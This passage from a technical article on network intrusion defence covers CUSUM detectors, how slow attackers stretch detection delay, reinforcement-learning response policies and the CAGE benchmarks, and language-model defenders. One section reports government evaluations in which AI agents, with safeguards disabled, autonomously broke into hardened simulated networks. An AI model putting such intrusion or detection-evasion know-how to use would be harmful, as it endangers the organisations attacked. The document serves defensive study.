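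Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. Having one every 35 days instead of every 3.5 adds under five steps, or 2.3 minutes. This helps when many detectors run at once. If the firm ran a separate CUSUM on each of its 43 hosts with the original threshold, it would get a false alarm about every two hours. Raising each threshold by log 43, or 3.8, would restore the 3.5-day interval for the whole firm and lengthen the delay from 9 minutes to about 13. A detector that judged each step alone and alerted on any failed login would produce a false alarm every five minutes.

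The formula assumes that observations are independent, but failed logins are not. After a compulsory password change, for example, many employees may mistype their new passwords on the same morning, and the sum will climb as it would in an attack. The real interval between false alarms can therefore be much shorter than 3.5 days.

### Attacks that the detector has no model of

CUSUM also needs f₁, the probability of each observation during an attack. Nobody knows f₁ for a new kind of attack, and a wrong guess can greatly delay detection. In the example, f₁ assumed failed logins in 50% of steps. Suppose the attacker guesses passwords more slowly, so that logins fail in only 20% of steps. That is still twice the normal rate, but the sum now falls by 0.15 per step on average, and the detector will raise an alert only after a chance run of failed logins. With this choice of f₁, the sum tends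 to rise only if logins fail in more than about 27% of steps.

Non-parametric versions of CUSUM avoid the need for f₁. The one in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) takes a statistic that should rise in an attack, subtracts its normal mean and accumulates the difference. Researchers have proposed variants for detecting attacks on electricity grids. The anomaly score aₜ of any detector from the previous section could serve as the statistic:

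Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + aₜ − μ − k)

where μ is the mean score on quiet data and k is a small allowance, common in practice, that makes the sum drift downwards in normal operation. If a laptop's mean score is 0.40 and k is 0.05, an intrusion that raises the mean to 0.65 adds 0.2 per step. With a threshold of 4, the detector raises an alert after about 20 steps, or 10 minutes.

This version can catch an attack that nobody has described, but only if the attack raises the score by more than the allowance. An intrusion that moved the laptop's mean score from 0.40 to 0.44 would usually leave the sum near zero. The guarantee about false alarms also no longer holds, because the sum doesn't consist of log-likelihood ratios, so the firm has to set the threshold by running the rule on quiet records and counting the alerts. Observing ten false alarms at a rate of one every 3.5 days takes about five weeks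 of records, but checking a claim of one false alarm a year in the same way would take ten years.

### How a slow attacker avoids detection

An attacker can give the detector less information per step by doing less in each step. The table applies the formula to the password server, with one false alarm per 10,000 steps. The detector is assumed to have each attacker's exact guessing rate, which is the best case for the defender.

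| Average time between guesses | Steps with a failed login | Information per step (nats) | Detection delay | Guesses before the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68 seconds | 50% | 0.51 | 9 minutes | 8 |
| 2¼ minutes | 30% | 0.15 | 30 minutes | 13 |
| 4½ minutes | 20% | 0.044 | 1.7 hours | 23 |
| 9 minutes | 15% | 0.012 | 6.3 hours | 42 |

From each row to the next, the attacker's speed halves but the detection delay more than triples, so the attacker makes more guesses in total before being detected. For small changes in activity, the information per step is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Halving the activity therefore roughly quadruples the delay and doubles what the attacker gets done.

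If he slows down further, to a guess every 45 minutes, the formula gives a delay of almost six days. The formula no longer holds at that point, because the delay is longer than the 3.5 days between false alarms and the detector would probably have raised an alert by chance before it had gathered enough evidence. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses this situation, with an attacker who knows the detector's false-alarm limit and keeps his activity correspondingly close to normal. The paper derives conditions under which even the best possible delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm. Under those conditions, making false alarms ten times rarer makes the delay about ten times longer instead of adding a couple of minutes.

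The result applies to an attacker who can adjust their activity precisely and has no deadline. A spy reading email may come close to fitting this description, but a ransomware group eventually has to encrypt thousands of files, which it cannot easily disguise as ordinary office work.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

In practice, intrusions go undetected for far longer than nine minutes. The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT staff. Some spies hide in routers and other devices at the edge of the network, which typically don't produce the records that security software needs, so statistical methods have no evidence to accumulate. BRICKSTORM, malware found on such devices, has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days, Kutscher reports,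 while firms commonly delete their logs after 90 days.

Dwell time can also be much longer than the detection delay, because an intruder may stay undiscovered long after the first alert if nobody believed it. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, someone outside the victim organisation was the first to find evidence of the intrusion. Mandiant's sample probably also overrepresents slow detections, because a firm that catches an intruder in nine minutes has little reason to call in investigators.

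The median hand-off between criminal groups took 22 seconds, but only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In a typical case, a CUSUM with 30-second steps would not have completed its first step before the hand-off, so the detector has to catch the spread through the network that follows.

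### Attacks run by AI agents

Kutscher's figures mostly describe human attackers, and AI agents have since become much more capable of running intrusions alone. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) notes that the same model struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

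AISI and a US security firm then spent five months building a much harder cyber range, called Zero Energy. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started on a machine with network access but no passwords for the company's domains. They had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research domain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

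| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and a misconfigured router let the agents pose as machines inside the network. But AISI thought better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the agents' results.

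The test therefore measures how fast these models can break into a good network when nobody is trying to stop them, not how soon a defender would notice. The times are still encouraging for detection, since the median run of 15.4 hours contains about 1,850 steps of 30 seconds. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, CUSUM would need only 0.005 nats of information per step to raise an alert by the end of such a run. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in normally distributed data provides that much information, and Xie and colleagues use this shift as an example of a change too small to see in a graph. Detection would be harder in real traffic, because daily and weekly rhythms would hide so small a shift, and an alert at the very end of an attack is not much use. But an agent that causes a noticeably larger shift should trigger an alert hours before the attack ends, which is useful provided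 that something responds to it.

So far, the agents that criminals use seem to be noisy. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Two months earlier, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had said that no rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software patches was yet visible. The NCSC found the new attack tools faster and more exhaustive than unaided human attackers, but their noise made them easy to detect.

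It warned that this may change if future tools are designed to prioritise stealth. Waiting nine minutes between password guesses is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it cheaply on a thousand networks at once.

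## Learning which response to take

When the detector raises an alert, the response policy chooses an action, and every action does some harm if the alert is false. Which action the policy learns to choose depends heavily on how the training simulator scores its choices.

### The actions and the reward

The last column of this table gives the reward for each action in Yawning Titan, a simple British network simulator.

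| Action | Gain | Cost | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Work continues, and later alerts may settle the question | An intruder gets more time | +0.5 |
| Inspect | Better evidence | Delay | 0 |
| Remove malicious processes | Ends the visible attack and keeps the host online | The attacker may have another way in | not listed |
| Restore a host | Wipes out the attacker's foothold on it | The host goes offline and recent work may be lost | −1 |
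| Isolate a host | Stops the attack spreading from it | Its user or service is cut off until someone reconnects it | −10 |
| Block traffic between parts of the network | Stops the spread even from hosts that nobody suspects | Legitimate traffic stops too | not listed |
| Deploy a decoy | Delays the attacker, and any contact with the decoy is suspicious | Set-up, and no help for hosts already compromised | −8 |

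These values make isolating one host as bad as restoring ten. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) calls them arbitrary and notes that nobody has clearly justified them. At the forty-laptop firm, isolating the accountant's laptop for an afternoon is probably less disruptive than wiping it, but isolating the password server stops everyone's work. The penalty should therefore depend on the host as well as the action.

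A reward that combines breach losses with availability costs can be written as

rₜ = −(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) − k(aₜ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the attacker controls host i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the loss for each step the attacker controls that host, and k(aₜ) is the action's availability penalty. For an action such as isolation, k should apply at every step until someone reverses the action. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2022) describes a widely used set of values: w is 0.1 for an employee's machine and 1 for a server, the penalty for restoring any host is 1, and the penalty for disruption of the most important server is 10. If the attacker controls three employees' laptops and the file server while the policy restores one of the laptops, the reward for that step is −0.3 − 1 − 1 = −2.3.

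### Training step by step

Training repeats a short loop, shown here with details from a simulated network of 13 hosts that Bates and colleagues used:

1. The policy receives an observation. It consists of 52 bits, four for each host, which record signs of scanning or exploitation and the attacker's apparent level of access.
2. A neural network turns the observation into a probability for each of 145 actions, and the software draws one action at random according to those probabilities.
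3. The simulator carries out the action, lets the attacker move, and returns a reward and the next observation.
4. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the neural network so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely.

Each episode ends after 100 steps, and the simulator then resets the network. Bates and colleagues trained each policy for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. If each step took 30 seconds, this would take more than two years on a live network, and the policy would act almost at random early in training.

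**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, one of the most common algorithms in this field, trains two neural networks. The first is the policy πθ(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The second, called the critic, estimates V(s), the total discounted reward to expect from state s. (In practice both receive the observation in place of the state.) If Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a, the advantage A = Q(s, a) − V(s) says how much better that action is than the policy's average. The basic update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage:

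θ ← θ + α E[ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) Aₜ ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and ∇ gives its direction. One unlucky batch, in which every restore happened to go badly, could push the policy into never restoring anything. PPO reduces this danger by maximising a different objective, which Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) set out in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*:

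L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ], with ρₜ = πθ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The update is then θ ← θ + α∇L(θ). The ratio ρₜ compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and "clip" holds it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. Suppose the old policy restored the file server with probability 0.10 and this turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but going further adds nothing until the policy has collected a new batch. If the restore turned out badly, there is likewise nothing to gain from going below 0.08. Meanwhile the critic, with parameters φ, moves its estimate towards the total reward Rₜ that actually followed:

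φ ← φ − α∇(Vφ(sₜ) − Rₜ)²

**Q-learning** learns the values Q(s, a) directly and normally takes the action with the highest one. After each step, which earns reward r and leads to state s′, it applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose the current value of restoring the file server after two alerts is −3. The policy restores it, receives −1, and reaches a state whose best action is worth −0.5. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the new value is −3 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.495 + 3) = −2.85. Restoring now looks slightly less bad than before.

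A table of such values would need up to 2⁵² rows (about 4.5 quadrillion) for the 52-bit observation, so deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the values with a neural network. DQN training also includes some random actions, because a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never try a better one. In Bates and colleagues' DQN training, the share of random actions fell from 100% at the start to 0.5% at the end.

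### The CAGE challenges

Most published comparisons use CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions. The challenges are organised by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

The first challenge, in 2021, used a network of 13 hosts divided into sections for employees, company servers and operations. The attacker starts on one employee's machine and tries to disrupt the operational server. The policy cannot remove the attacker from that first machine. One scripted attacker, B-line, has the network layout in advance and goes directly to the operational server, while another, Meander, explores section by section. The score is the average total reward over 1,000 episodes, and the best possible score is zero.

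Foley and Highnam's team won by training one PPO policy against each attacker and a third policy, the controller, to choose between them at each step:

| Policy | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist did more than five times worse against the attacker it had not trained against. The controller solved this problem for two known attackers, but a firm cannot train a specialist for each intruder it will face.

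The second challenge, in 2022, kept a 13-host network and added up the scores against both attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, report these totals:

| Approach | Total score |
| --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | −3,112 |
| Random actions | −2,016 |
| Fixed rule that only restores | −824 |
| Organisers' PPO policy | −95 |
| Apple: vote among many PPO policies (second place) | −57.14 |
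| Cardiff University: hierarchical PPO (winner) | −54.57 |

Wolk and colleagues, who made the Apple entry, also trained a policy that received no false alerts, missed nothing and had the right specialist for each attacker. It scored −54.73, about the same as the winning entry, so the best entries had come close to the best possible score in this network against these attackers.

The learned policies had also become very dependent on the network and attacker used in training. When the Apple team swapped two of the company servers, which changed what some bits in the observation meant, their entry's score fell to −172.3, about three times as bad. The team then altered Meander so that it sometimes wasted turns attacking hosts it already controlled. The simple rule did better against this attacker, but the Apple entry did 38% worse, apparently because the attacker now did things that had never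 happened in training.

The third challenge was about drones. The fourth returned to company networks and made them harder to memorise by changing their size from episode to episode. Five policies each guard part of the network, and simulated employees occasionally fall for phishing. The reward depends mostly on whether those employees can work. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the best learned entry came fifth, behind four heuristic entries. According to the organisers, most other learned entries did poorly because they could not adapt to the changing network. The best learned entry represented the network as a graph of hosts and connections, so it did not need a fixed number of inputs.

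### How much a score means

Researchers usually compare new policies for the fourth CAGE challenge with KEEP, a graph-based policy with a published score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical policy with a published score of −129.53. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reproduces both scores to within three points but finds that they are easy to misread.

CybORG subtracts a point for every restore command, even one it discards because the policy's previous action is still running. The challenge's reward tables don't list this penalty. It made up 41% of KEEP's loss, and 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert in matched runs. H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes mostly from issuing fewer restore commands. This is a real advantage because restoring hosts disrupts work, but it doesn't mean that H-MARL Expert is better at stopping attackers.

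Scores also vary by chance because the policies draw their actions at random. Two sets of 100 episodes with the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points, whereas only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. Scores varied even more when KEEP was retrained from scratch. Three runs with a slightly corrected version of the original training code ended with average scores between −190 and −317. An attacker that concentrated on disruption made both policies' losses about six times as large.

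### What simulators leave out

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which grew out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, Hicks and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. A simulator may model the network and the people in it badly, or it may turn the defence problem into the wrong learning task. With either error, a policy can do well in the simulator by exploiting its quirks and then behave unpredictably on real machines.

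Time is hard to model. Most simulators have attacker and defender take turns of equal length, whereas real actions overlap and may take seconds or hours. Episodes also end and reset, which makes a policy less likely to account for an attacker who waits for months. Some researchers avoid fixed episodes by treating defence as an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing when to intervene.

A simulator can give a policy observations that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a bit that indicates whether a host is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call such observations "magic". Observations can also contain too little information. The 52 bits in the second CAGE challenge include no anomaly scores, so a policy trained on them cannot learn to treat a score just above the threshold differently from an extreme one. Cyberwheel, a simulator that the workshop recommended, builds its observations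 from existing detection tools.

Simulated attackers are usually fixed scripts. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) needed only one rule to recognise one such attacker, Meander, because it scans two different hosts within its first four moves. Real intruders are much less predictable. Simulated employees matter just as much as simulated attackers, because a policy that has never seen ordinary work may learn to stop attacks by disrupting that work.

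As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no production system that used a response policy trained by reinforcement learning. Simulators leave out so much that a good score in one is weak grounds for letting a policy control a firm's servers.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward in the CAGE challenges is dense, meaning that almost every event changes it. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations. Dense rewards make learning easier because the policy gets constant feedback, but their values also determine how the policy trades one outcome against another. In the second CAGE challenge, restoring a laptop carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, even though the laptop may be the attacker's route to the servers.

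Bates and colleagues tested whether this matters. They trained PPO policies with five rewards in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 hosts, and four rewards in MiniCAGE, a corrected version of the second CAGE challenge. They ran training 25 times for each set-up and tested each finished policy over 1,000 episodes. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they counted the compromised hosts at the worst moment of each step. The table gives the average count and the average over the worst 5% of results; lower is better.

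| Reward in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan: average | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | Worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 if no host is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 if none, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 if all are | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 per compromised host | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| The same plus action costs | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

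MiniCAGE needed slightly different reward rules. The positive reward accounted for the attacker's permanent foothold among the employees' machines, and the negative reward applied when the attacker disrupted the operational server. The last row used the challenge's standard reward.

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards with a positive part clearly performed best. On the 50-host network, with the attacker moving first, they led to the best possible policy in all 25 runs, while the dense rewards never did. The purely negative reward failed because disasters became rarer as the policy improved, which left less to learn from. Making the turn order random raised the average count from 0.9 to 4.5 for the best reward, and from 5.7 to 13.2 for the dense reward with action costs.

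The MiniCAGE results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that well-designed sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. Average results were close, but the worst 5% were clearly worse with sparse rewards than with the standard one. Policies trained with the standard reward mostly restored company servers and left employees' machines alone, so the attacker often gained high-level access to the servers but disrupted the operational server only 0.03 times per episode. Policies trained with the purely positive reward kept restoring employees' machines. This largely confined the attacker to those machines, but the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix this, and they doubt that any real firm would sacrifice its other servers to protect one. But a manufacturer whose production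 line stops when that server is disrupted might prefer the standard reward.

The evidence on availability is also mixed. In MiniCAGE, policies trained with the purely positive reward restored a host in 66 of 100 steps, even though it carried no penalty for restoring, compared with 86 for the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, they restored a host at every step, compared with 81 of 100 steps for policies penalised for restoring. No firm could operate with restores that frequent, so a policy trained on such a reward would need separate limits on disruptive actions.

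Online adaptation is also limited because the positive reward depends on knowing that no host is compromised. This information is available in the simulator but not in a real firm. If a policy kept learning in operation, its reward would have to be inferred from alerts, some of them false.

There is also a way to add feedback without changing which policy is best, called potential-based shaping. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a version of it as a comparison in the first two CAGE challenges:

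r′ₜ = rₜ + λ[ γΦ(oₜ₊₁) − Φ(oₜ) ]

Here Φ is higher when the alerts look less serious, and λ sets the strength of the feedback. The policy receives extra reward when the network seems to become safer and loses it when the network seems to get worse again, so it cannot accumulate reward by going back and forth. However, the standard proof assumes that Φ depends on the true state, and Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable function exists when the policy observes only part of the network.

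### Defenders built on language models

A large language model can choose responses without training in a simulator. The operator describes the network and the available actions in a prompt, and the model selects one. Its parameters stay fixed, so it does not learn a new policy from the results.

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested language models as defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. A team of five defenders using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547 on average against several attackers, while a team using a version of KEEP scored −493. The language models did worse than no defence against an attacker that concentrated on disruption. Their runs took 78 minutes on average, compared with 45 seconds for the KEEP team.

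The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. Each experiment had only two episodes, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell the models how the simulator would score them. The prompt also warned that restoring hosts and blocking traffic disrupt service. This may explain why o3-mini, a stronger model whose choices the researchers examined, relied on decoys and avoided restoring hosts. o3-mini gave a readable reason for each action, which a PPO policy cannot do, but some of the reasons were wrong. For example, it sometimes confused one teammate's message with another's. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025 and is far weaker than the models that broke into AISI's hardest cyber range in 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what current models could do.

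A more recent result favours prompting. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on security text and given a carefully structured prompt beat a PPO policy in a modified version of the second CAGE challenge. The PPO policy was an ordinary baseline, though, and the result can't be compared with those of the competition's winners because the scoring was modified. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) extends prompting to two fixed models in Cyberwheel, one to plan and the other to carry out the plan.

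Tholl and colleagues then trained a neural network with only 64,910 parameters to copy the language model. For 240 episodes, the small network received the language model's recommendation at each step and adjusted its parameters to reduce

L(θ) = −log πθ(a_teacher | s)

which is large when the small network thinks the recommended action unlikely. The result is a learned policy, about 120,000 times smaller than its teacher, and it also beat the PPO baseline. But when the researchers let such policies go on to learn from the simulator's reward, none of their methods consistently did better than the teacher. Copying is a promising way to get a language model's judgement at the speed of a small network, and it probably copies the teacher's mistakes as well.

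Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, used a language model only at the start of PPO training. They phased out its advice over the first 64 episodes, after which the policy learned from rewards alone. Compared with an unguided policy, the guided one began with an average reward of about 55 instead of 25 and reached a good level about 4,500 episodes sooner, but both finished at about the same level. The main benefit is therefore faster training with fewer obviously bad actions, which matters more on an expensive, realistic test network than in a fast simulator.

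Language models can also write the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make the reward for a decoy-placing policy in Cyberwheel more "proactive", then trained the policy with PPO. The original reward subtracted 20 points for each decoy. Claude's first version added 20 points per decoy instead, and the policy placed more decoys but usually delayed the attacker for less time than the best alternative. A second version subtracted 5 points per decoy and penalised doing nothing. It increased the number of steps that the attacker needed in 95% of episodes from 13 to 18 for an attacker labelled stealthy and from 10 to 15 for one labelled aggressive, but reduced it from 15 to 11 for the standard attacker.

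These differences may be largely noise. The three attackers followed the same script, and their labels changed only the rewards used in training. Each comparison used 50 episodes, so a 95% figure depends on the two or three episodes in which the attacker was fastest.

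## Connecting the detector to the response policy

Engineers can connect a detector to a response policy in four main ways, which differ in what information the policy receives and in how they fail.

| Connection | What the policy receives | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert as a switch | A signal that a score has passed the threshold | An attack that scores below the threshold never starts the policy |
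| Score as an input | The anomaly score itself | Retraining the detector changes what a given score means |
| Belief | A probability of compromise based on all the scores so far | Poor calibration or correlated alerts make the probability wrong |
| Novelty check | A signal that the situation is unlike those in training | Unfamiliar situations may be harmless, and familiar ones may not be |

A defender can use several of these at once, for example by keeping a belief for each host and adding a novelty check.

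### Alerts that switch the policy on

In the simplest arrangement, the policy runs only when a score passes the threshold. Because this happens only occasionally, the policy can be slow and elaborate. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to investigate alerts. The model generates questions, such as which other hosts the suspicious one has contacted, and helper models look up the answers in recorded traffic. It then produces a provisional verdict, which another model can send back for more evidence. On alerts from benchmark infiltration traffic, the full investigation reached an F1 of 0.731, compared with 0.515 for a verdict based only on the alert and the initial evidence.

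The model learns to investigate rather than respond, because it works on recordings after the event and cannot block anything. The alerts seem to come from detection rules, since the evidence store links them to rules. But the same arrangement could suit an anomaly detector that raises many false alarms. An analyst could not keep up with the forty-laptop firm's 1,000 false alerts a day, but software that took a minute over each would finish in under 17 hours.

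An intrusion whose anomaly scores all stay below the threshold never triggers the response policy. Three neighbouring laptops that each score just below the threshold may be more suspicious than one that scores just above it, but only the one above it triggers the policy.

### Anomaly scores as inputs

A policy that receives the anomaly score itself can respond differently to borderline and extreme cases. Bierbrauer, Schabinger and colleagues built such a system at West Point, the US military academy (*Autonomous Cyber Warfare Agents*, 2023). They wanted the system to learn a playbook instead of having experts write one.

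The CLAPBAC detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It learned from a few days of ordinary packet headers, without labelled attacks, and gives each new packet a score from zero upwards. The test network had six virtual desktop machines in three sections, and software generated emails and file transfers as background traffic. An attacker who had taken over one section ran Nmap, a tool for mapping networks, every eight seconds.

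For each packet, the policy could call it malicious, call it benign or inspect the machine that sent it. A correct call earned 2.5 points and a wrong one lost 15. A careful inspection always determined whether the packet was malicious and earned 5 points minus the average time it took. The policy could also choose a quicker inspection that worked two thirds of the time. Another option, counting files, was deliberately useless and was included to check that training was working.

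The researchers read a simple playbook off the learned policy:

- Below a score of 4, call the packet benign.
- From 4 to 7.5, carry out a careful inspection.
- Above 7.5, call the packet malicious.

This three-part shape follows from the rewards. Let p be the probability that a packet with a given score belongs to a scan. Calling the packet malicious earns 2.5p − 15(1 − p) on average, and calling it benign earns 2.5(1 − p) − 15p. If an inspection loses 4 points for the time it takes, it earns 1 point overall, which makes it the best choice whenever p is between about 9% and 91%. Training in effect found the scores at which p crosses such limits. This required labels, which the researchers obtained by matching packets to the logged times of the scans, so only the detector was unsupervised.

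The trained system made no errors in hours of testing, though the task was narrow. The attacker only scanned the network, and the policy's final output was a report, so a false alarm would not have taken a server offline. At first the scans were easy to spot because Nmap's packets had lengths that never occurred in the background traffic. The researchers removed this clue by adding random filler to the packets, and the system still made no errors. The emulated network had real operating systems and real scans, but its traffic was much more regular than an office network's.

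The playbook also depends on a particular version of CLAPBAC. If the firm retrained the detector after a software update and ordinary packets scored 5 instead of 1, the policy would inspect the sender of every ordinary packet until someone retrained it too.

Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, deliberately keep the score away from the policy. Their detector is an autoencoder that learns from harmless traffic, using only port numbers and byte counts. A separate PPO policy looks at five-minute windows of traffic and decides whether to contain or allow each one. Only then do the two outputs meet:

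priority = action × anomaly score

where the action is 1 for "contain" and 0 for "allow". A language model examines the windows with the highest priority, and a human analyst makes the final decision. The researchers' reason for the separation is to prevent "feature leakage", by which they mean that a policy given the score might lean on it and look better in tests than it is.

Because the two outputs are multiplied, a window that the policy allows has a priority of zero even if it has the highest anomaly score of the day. The policy learned from labelled attacks, so it is most likely to miss new kinds of attack, which is where an unsupervised detector should help. Adding the outputs would avoid this problem, as would sending windows with very high scores to the analyst regardless of the policy's output.

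### Updating a belief

A defender can also convert the scores into a belief before the policy uses them. The update uses Bayes' theorem and is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability of a compromise divided by the probability of none:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | compromised) / P(evidence | not compromised)

Suppose the defender starts with a 1% belief that the accountant's laptop is compromised, or odds of 1 to 99. The detector then raises an alert that is five times as likely on a compromised laptop as on a clean one. The odds become 5 to 99, a belief of about 5%. A second, independent alert of the same kind raises the odds to 25 to 99, a belief of about 20%.

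Suppose isolating the laptop causes a loss of 10, an unanswered breach causes a loss of 100, and isolation prevents the entire breach loss. If b is the believed probability of a breach, leaving the laptop alone causes an average loss of 100b, so isolation is better when b is above 10%. A defender using this one-step rule waits after the first alert and isolates the laptop after the second.

Steps without an alert also count as evidence, because they make compromise less likely. If these alerts occur in 10% of steps on a compromised laptop and 2% on a clean one, each step without an alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.90/0.98, or 0.92. If the defender had not acted on the second alert, ten such steps would have brought the estimated probability of compromise back to just under 10%.

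The full update for a POMDP also allows for an intrusion that starts between observations. If q is the chance of this in one step, the belief first rises from b to b + (1 − b)q, and the new evidence then changes the odds as before. (CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same likelihood ratios, but has no starting probability.)

The detector is easier to replace if the policy receives a belief rather than raw scores. A new detector needs new likelihood ratios, but a belief of 20% should still mean the same thing, so the policy can often stay unchanged.

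### Calibration and correlated alerts

The ratio of five is hard to obtain because records from quiet weeks show how often a clean laptop scores above 0.9, but not how often a compromised one does. For that, the firm needs data from past incidents, hired testers or staged attacks in a cyber range. An unsupervised detector can be trained without labelled attacks, but the firm needs some to convert the scores into probabilities. It needs far fewer than it would to train a classifier, because it only has to estimate how a single number is distributed.

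Calibration means turning scores into probabilities that match real frequencies. Of all the hosts that the defender believes are 20% likely to be compromised, about one in five should be. Suppose the 2% figure for clean laptops came from a quiet test period, and new software has since raised it to 6%. The true ratio is then 10/6, or about 1.7, and two alerts justify a belief of only 2.7%. A defender still using the old ratio would compute 20% and isolate the laptop. Testing the detector on staged attacks can cause a similar error if they are noisier than real ones, because the detector then looks more sensitive than it is.

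Even perfectly calibrated scores lead to wrong beliefs if the defender multiplies the ratios of alerts that aren't independent. The monthly maintenance job might set off one alert because it moves a lot of data and another because it opens a lot of files. If the second alert always accompanies the first, it adds no information, so its ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 5%. If the defender counts it as independent, the belief rises to 20% and the defender takes the file server offline. Ten such alerts, all counted as independent, would raise the belief from 1% to 99.999%.

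One remedy is to group alerts that probably have the same cause and count each group once. Another is to estimate the ratio for each combination of alerts directly, but this takes much more data. Ten types of alert can occur in 1,024 possible combinations in a single step, and most of these will hardly ever appear in the firm's records. Both remedies work only if the readings are genuine, and an attacker may be able to falsify them.

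### When to stop watching and act

The 10% rule ignores the option of finding out more. Suppose that the defender can inspect the laptop, which takes one step and gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the laptop is compromised. The delay costs 5 if it is. At a belief of 20%, isolating immediately costs 10. Inspecting first, and isolating only if the result is positive, costs 5.6 on average:

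- 1.0 for the delay
- 2.6 for isolating after a positive result
- 2.0 for breaches that the inspection misses

Inspecting is therefore the better choice at 20%. With these numbers, the defender should leave the laptop alone if its belief is below 1.3%, inspect between 1.3% and 39%, and isolate above 39%. The option to inspect raises the threshold for isolation from 10% to 39%, and the resulting policy has the same three-part structure as the West Point playbook.

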